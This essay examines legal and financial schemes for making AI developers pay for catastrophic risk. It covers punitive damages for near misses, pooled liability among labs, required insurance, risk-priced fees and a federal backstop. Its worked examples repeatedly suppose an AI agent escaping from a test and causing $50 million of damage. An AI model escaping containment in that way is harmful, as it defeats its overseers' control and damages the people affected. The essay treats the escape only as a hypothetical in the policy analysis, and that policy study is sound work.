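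Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer could not pay for most of the disaster if it happened. The model also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss, in which an agent escapes from a test and does $50 million of damage. Courts can add punitive damages only if the near miss happens, so the award must be $100 billion for the developer's expected payment to be $1 billion. In general, the award is N / q, where N is the expected uninsurable harm and q is the chance of a near miss.

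A precaution that halves the chance of the $10 trillion disaster would then save the developer $500 million in expected damages, provided it could pay the award.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

S is the plaintiff's punitive damages, C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. In the example, the plaintiff lost $50 million and the expected loss was 1% of that, or $500,000. C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub> is therefore 100, and the award is again $100 billion.

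Weil's suggestion that courts could estimate C<sub>T</sub> from the harm the system has actually done would undermine the formula. In the example, C<sub>T</sub> would become $50 million and the award would fall to $1 billion. With a 1% chance of having to pay it, the developer would expect to pay only $10 million.

The last part of the formula gives more weight to accidents that are closely related to the larger danger. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, E<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, E<sub>P</sub> is 0.2. E<sub>A</sub> is the average value across all compensable harm.

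The table adds a second kind of accident to the example.

| | Agent escapes | Chatbot gives bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if it happens | $50 million | $5 million |
| Chance of it happening | 1% | 10% |
| Expected damage | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| E<sub>P</sub> | 1 | 0.2 |
| Punitive award | $83 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Expected punitive payment | $833 million | $167 million |

The two expected payments add up to $1 billion, most of it from the escape. Fixing only the medical advice would not reduce the developer's expected punitive damages, because the award for an escape would rise to $100 billion. The developer can reduce its expected damages by making the $10 trillion disaster less likely.

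### How large would the awards be?

On AXRP, Weil described a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, the deaths of all eight billion people alive would be an $80 quadrillion loss, not counting future generations.

| Risk from the model | Expected harm | Award if the near miss had a 10% chance | Award if the near miss had a 1% chance |
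|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 in a million chance of extinction | $80 billion | $800 billion | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction | $8 trillion | $80 trillion | $800 trillion |

Anthropic could probably pay $100 billion in near-miss damages. A lab worth $10 billion could pay only a tenth of that, so it would expect to pay $100 million for a risk with an expected cost to the public of $1 billion. Making a hyperscaler jointly liable would restore the full incentive to reduce that risk. Near-miss damages make upstream liability more useful, because suppliers that could never pay for a $10 trillion disaster could pay $100 billion for a near miss.

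Awards for extinction risk would exceed what the whole supply chain could pay unless the risk was tiny. If the defendants had $1 trillion and the near miss had a 1% chance of happening, they could pay the full award only if the extinction risk was no more than about one in 8 million.

Under Weil's plan, suppliers would not necessarily have to help pay these awards. He told AXRP that victims could potentially sue every company that helped build or deploy a model, but strict liability would apply only to those whose own activity was abnormally dangerous. A provider that just rented out machines would probably owe nothing unless it had been careless. A legislature could change that, though courts may be reluctant to make a blameless supplier pay damages meant partly as punishment.

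### Would courts award such large sums?

American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so victims of ordinary carelessness cannot get them. A legislature could remove that requirement, but it could not override the Constitution's due process clause, which limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be acceptable. For $50 million of damage, that would allow about $450 million, while Weil's formula calls for $100 billion.

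In 1993, the Court did allow juries to consider harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused but did not. That ruling gives Weil some support, but in 2007 the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. A legislature might have more success with a separate penalty paid to the government, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

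Estimating the risk would be difficult too. Weil suggests that experts test the model for each way it might cause a catastrophe, then estimate the chance that it could and the chance that it would if it could. If both are 1% and the harm would be $10 trillion, the expected harm is $1 billion. The total across these scenarios would be a minimum, because the experts might miss some.

The estimate should reflect what a reasonable developer could have known when it trained or released the model. After the accident, the developer will probably withdraw the model, so the remaining danger may be small. But the accident makes the model look more dangerous than it did before. Jurors would have to ignore both facts, which would be difficult.

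A jury considering the Hugging Face break-in, for example, might have to decide whether OpenAI's tests carried a one in a million or a one in a thousand chance of a far worse disaster. The award would be a thousand times larger in the second case.

Weil isn't very worried about such errors, as long as juries are not consistently too harsh or too lenient. That view would be right if defendants could pay any award. But suppose a lab has $100 billion and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $180 billion. The average award is $100 billion, but the lab would pay only $60 billion on average, because it can't pay more than the $100 billion it has.

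A simpler formula could reduce the guesswork. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one in which damages rise exponentially with the number of warning signs present from a fixed list. Weil objects that many of the signs are matters of degree and that Hanson gives them all equal weight. Weil would still welcome a simpler formula if it tracked the risk well.

Trout makes a broader criticism. He thinks near misses closely related to the worst risks may be hard to find, and that developers would get only a vague signal about what to fix. They might see good lawyers as a more reliable investment than safety improvements.

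### How developers could avoid near-miss damages

Weil's formula is designed to stop a developer from saving money by preventing near misses without reducing the risk of the larger disaster. If the developer halves the chance of a near miss but leaves the chance of the $10 trillion disaster unchanged, the award doubles and the developer's expected payment stays at $1 billion.

This protection fails if the developer can prevent near misses entirely, because the developer then pays nothing. It also fails if the developer can't pay the award. The lab worth $10 billion would lose everything whether the award was $100 billion or $200 billion. Halving the chance of a near miss would therefore cut the lab's expected payment from $100 million to $50 million without making the public any safer.

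Hiding a near miss would be even cheaper. Ramakrishnan suggests several ways legislatures could discourage this. They could make developers pay extra damages for failing to look for and disclose harmful incidents, or for failing to hire independent investigators. They could also make directors and officers personally liable if a catastrophe happens and the company had not hired such investigators. This could help because an executive may care more about losing a house than about the shareholders losing $10 billion. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would fully remove the incentive not to look for risks.

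He also warns that a company facing ruin may "gamble for resurrection". Suppose the lab worth $10 billion has had a near miss and expects a $100 billion award against it in three years. It has almost nothing left to lose, so it might rush out a dangerous new model in the hope of earning enough to survive. A cloud provider that shared liability would still have plenty to lose and could refuse to supply the computing power. A regulator could also suspend the lab's work, which would be more reliable.

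### Making AI companies pay for one another's disasters

Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, would increase the money available after a catastrophe. If a frontier developer could not pay all the damages it owed, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the claims owed by a bankrupt insurer.

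In the $100 billion example, the lab would pay $10 billion and its competitors $90 billion. A competitor responsible for 40% of the remainder would owe $36 billion. If the lab took the $300 million precaution, halving the 2% chance of disaster, this competitor would save $360 million in expected payments, so it would have reason to pay for the entire precaution if necessary. A competitor with a 10% share would save only $90 million and might wait for someone else to act.

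Friedman hopes companies would respond by monitoring one another, agreeing on safety practices and audits, and sharing tools that make models safer. A developer that invented such a tool would have more reason to share it, because sharing would reduce what the developer pays for its competitors' accidents. The companies could also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Friedman would add an exemption from competition law if necessary, although companies might misuse it to keep out new rivals.

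Developers know more about AI safety than cloud providers do, but they have less power over one another than cloud providers have over them. OpenAI can't cut off Anthropic's computing. It also might not learn that Anthropic had skipped a test, and Anthropic would have good reason to keep its training methods secret from a competitor.

#### Who pays, and when?

Each company's share would depend on its risk, which Friedman suggests estimating from how much computing it uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue. The agency that insures American bank deposits also uses a formula to set banks' contributions.

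But those figures mostly measure size. Two labs that use the same amount of computing and earn the same revenue could owe the same share even if one tests its models thoroughly and the other barely tests them. The careful lab would owe less only if the formula included something like the results of independent audits.

Shared liability can create moral hazard, because the company that causes a disaster knows others will help pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make that company spend everything it has before the others pay anything. The lab in the example would still lose $10 billion, so its incentive to be careful would not change. If the others started paying after it had lost $5 billion, a precaution that halved the risk would be worth $50 million to the lab instead of $100 million.

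Friedman still sees reasons to step in earlier. A bankrupt lab might have been close to an important safety discovery, or a less careful company might buy its models and hire its staff. He suggests that the other companies could make their payments as loans. He also argues that if moral hazard made labs more reckless, their competitors would have even more reason to police them. That helps only if the competitors can see what the labs are doing.

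#### Could cloud providers join?

Google would already be in the pool as a frontier developer, so money from its cloud business could help pay victims. Companies that supply computing but do not develop frontier models would be outside the pool. A law could add them and base their shares on how much computing they rent to frontier developers, which appears in their billing records.

Adding providers would bring in more money and give the pool a way to enforce its safety rules. If a lab refused an audit that the other members had agreed to, its provider could refuse to rent it a larger cluster. A provider should owe more when its own customer causes a disaster. Otherwise it would pay almost as much for harm done by labs it had never served, and would have little reason to watch its own customers.

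Even with cloud providers in it, the pool might pay for a $1 trillion disaster but not a $10 trillion one. As Friedman acknowledges, the pool would also achieve little if courts rarely held the first company liable. It would not cover the start-up with $5 million that causes $1 billion of damage with an open model, unless the law extended the pool to disasters caused by smaller companies.

### Insurance that rises with a model's capabilities

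Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with the amount rising as their models became more capable of causing harm, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. A regulator could set a provisional amount before training and revise it after testing the finished model.

Weil explained on AXRP that a regulator that licenses models has to decide whether each one should be released, whereas under his plan the regulator would decide only how much harm the model could do. An insurer would then judge how likely that harm was, and the developer would decide whether the model was worth the premium.

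Suppose a regulator requires $10 billion of cover for a model that could help someone carry out a large cyberattack. If the insurer puts the chance of a full payout at 2% a year, it must charge at least $200 million a year. A developer that lowers the chance to 0.1% could pay as little as $10 million, before the insurer adds its costs and profit. Developers that underestimate the danger would have to convince the insurer, which would lose money if they were wrong.

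But such cover may be impossible to buy. Weil thought the largest insurance policies were around $10 billion, while Trout doubts that developers could buy much more than $500 million of cover for AI catastrophes. If the law required cover for the worst harm a model could do, and that was $1 trillion, nobody could legally release the model. This might be the right outcome if the model was that dangerous, but the insurance rule would effectively ban it without any insurer having judged how likely the harm was.

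Lower requirements would allow more models to be released, but the insurer would again have no financial reason to care about harm above the limit. Near-miss damages could partly solve this. An insurer that had to pay them would lose more after an accident if its customer had created a larger risk of catastrophe, so it would have reason to investigate that risk. Legislators would need to explicitly allow this coverage, since several states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages. The $100 billion award in the earlier example would also far exceed any policy on sale.

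Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money. Investors in these bonds receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens, and that money goes towards the losses. The AIUC-led study published by GovAI lists them among the possible ways to cover the largest AI risks. Their price can't reflect the risk of extinction, because investors would lose everything whether or not they owned the bonds.

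Cloud providers could help enforce an insurance requirement without being liable themselves. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry insurance against spills and other accidents. CSIS describes how the United States and its European allies used this requirement in 2012 to keep most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude, by cutting off their insurance. A cloud provider could likewise demand proof of insurance before renting out a large cluster, without having to read the customer's code or understand its models.

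Cloud providers would find it much easier to check that a customer has a certificate than to judge safety themselves. The check would work best for large training runs, since a start-up running a dangerous open model might never rent enough computing to need a certificate. The regulator would have to directly check any developer that owned its data centres.

### The government as insurer of last resort

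Governments often help pay for disasters that companies and insurers can't cover. Trout argues that a government can't credibly promise to leave victims without help, so it is already insuring the AI industry without charging for it. He proposes that developers pay in advance for the risks they create.

Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to join the proposed AI Disaster Insurance Program and pay a fee for each training run. The program would measure model size by how much computing the developer used, adjusted for improvements in efficiency. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts surveyed regularly would estimate how likely it was. If the experts thought a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the fee would be $1 billion.

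The expected cost is the same as under Weil's plan, but the developer pays it for certain instead of facing a 1% chance of owing $100 billion. A lab worth $10 billion could afford the fee, which would work even if no near miss ever happened.

#### How to get honest estimates

The experts would include the developers, who know their models best but would want to keep the fees low. Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people more if their answer is more common than the group predicted.

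Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a particular disaster is above 1 in 1,000, and what share of the other experts will say yes. The experts predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. "Yes" was more common than predicted, so the experts who chose it receive more. Those who said no receive less, because 60% gave that answer when the group had predicted 75%.

This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others believe. Someone who thinks the risk is high will usually expect that view to be more common than other people predict. Their best strategy is therefore to give their real opinion, as long as most others answer honestly too.

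A small payment would not persuade a developer to accept a fee increase of hundreds of millions of dollars. Trout's solutions include paying survey respondents much more and leaving out a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee. The developer might then be tempted to exaggerate the danger, since that would raise its competitors' fees but not its own. Trout would make sure most respondents were independent experts, fine anyone who colluded, and reward whistleblowers.

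He acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Even if the experts all answered honestly, they could all be wrong, and disasters are too rare to check their estimates against. It may also be hard to find enough experts who have no ties to the labs.

#### Would the fee make developers careful?

Trout criticises the fees that nuclear operators once paid for government protection because the fees depended only on a plant's maximum power. An operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more safely.

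Trout's own plan could have a similar problem. One of his sample questions is how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing is to cause a disaster. If fees were based on the answer, a careful lab and a careless one that used the same amount of computing would owe the same. The fee would discourage training large models, but it would give neither lab a reason to test them properly. Trout also mentions individual fees, which could fix this if the experts knew enough about each lab.

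Weil told AXRP that nobody can yet judge beforehand how risky a model is. If they could, he said, the government might simply decide whether to allow its release. He accepts that a tax could still be useful if the government were unsure of the model's benefits. But the near-miss awards he proposes also depend on estimates of risk, although juries would have an actual accident to help them.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, in which the government adds more money to projects that more companies support. The government adds up the square roots of the companies' contributions, squares the total, and pays the difference between that figure and what the companies contributed. The $2 billion safety technique described earlier would benefit five labs, but none would fund it alone. If each lab contributed $80 million, the government would add $1.6 billion,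 but it would add nothing if one lab contributed the same $400 million total by itself.

Upstream companies would not be liable under this plan, because Trout wants only developers to be responsible for these risks. But cloud providers could collect the fee, much as shops collect sales tax, and could refuse to start a large training run until the customer had paid.

### A federal backstop

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI disasters that insurers can't cover, modelled on the nuclear industry's system. Private insurance would pay first, then a pool funded by the AI industry, and the government would cover losses above that. Its illustrative figures, taken from the AIUC-led study, are about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

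If the pool held $25 billion, companies and their insurers would pay $25.5 billion after a $100 billion disaster, and the government would pay the remaining $74.5 billion. After a $10 trillion disaster, the government would pay more than 99%. Victims would be much better off than if they had to rely on the developer, but taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

Preparing the scheme before a disaster could prevent a wider economic crisis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. According to the study published by GovAI, an AI catastrophe that caused only about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew.

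CSIS wants Congress to wait for better data on AI accidents before committing the money. It also wants the law to specify which failures qualify, how large the losses must be and which official decides. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion of claims because the policies excluded acts of war. They settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. Victims of an AI disaster could face a similar delay if the law were unclear about whether the disaster qualified.

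According to CSIS, a government backstop would cost nothing if private insurers could cover all the losses, but this counts only the payments. Even if the government never pays, lenders and investors may worry less about a company's safety if they expect the government to cover its worst accident. The AIUC-led study found this kind of problem with the federal terrorism insurance scheme, which CSIS notes works in practice as a subsidy.

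The effect would be worse if Congress also capped liability at the pool's limit, because a company as rich as Anthropic would then have much less to lose. The government could instead pay victims quickly and then recover as much as possible from the responsible companies. Cloud providers could also contribute to the pool according to how much computing they rent to AI developers, and pay more if their customers fail safety audits.

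### What can a government do about extinction?

Trout points out that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks too. The fee in his plan could still help, because developers would pay it before anything went wrong. For extinction, the fee would be a tax on risk rather than insurance.

By the same arithmetic, a one in a million chance of extinction would mean a fee of $80 billion per training run. Most developers could not afford that, and the rest would have good reason to make their models safer first. But a developer that expected to earn $200 billion might pay and go ahead. The payment would not reduce the danger unless the government spent it on measures that did.

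If a government considers such a risk unacceptable at any price, it has to forbid the training run. It could also order cloud providers to refuse service until the developer shows that it has reduced the danger. The government could fine a provider that ignored the order or revoke its licence immediately, before a catastrophe that might leave no government to punish it.
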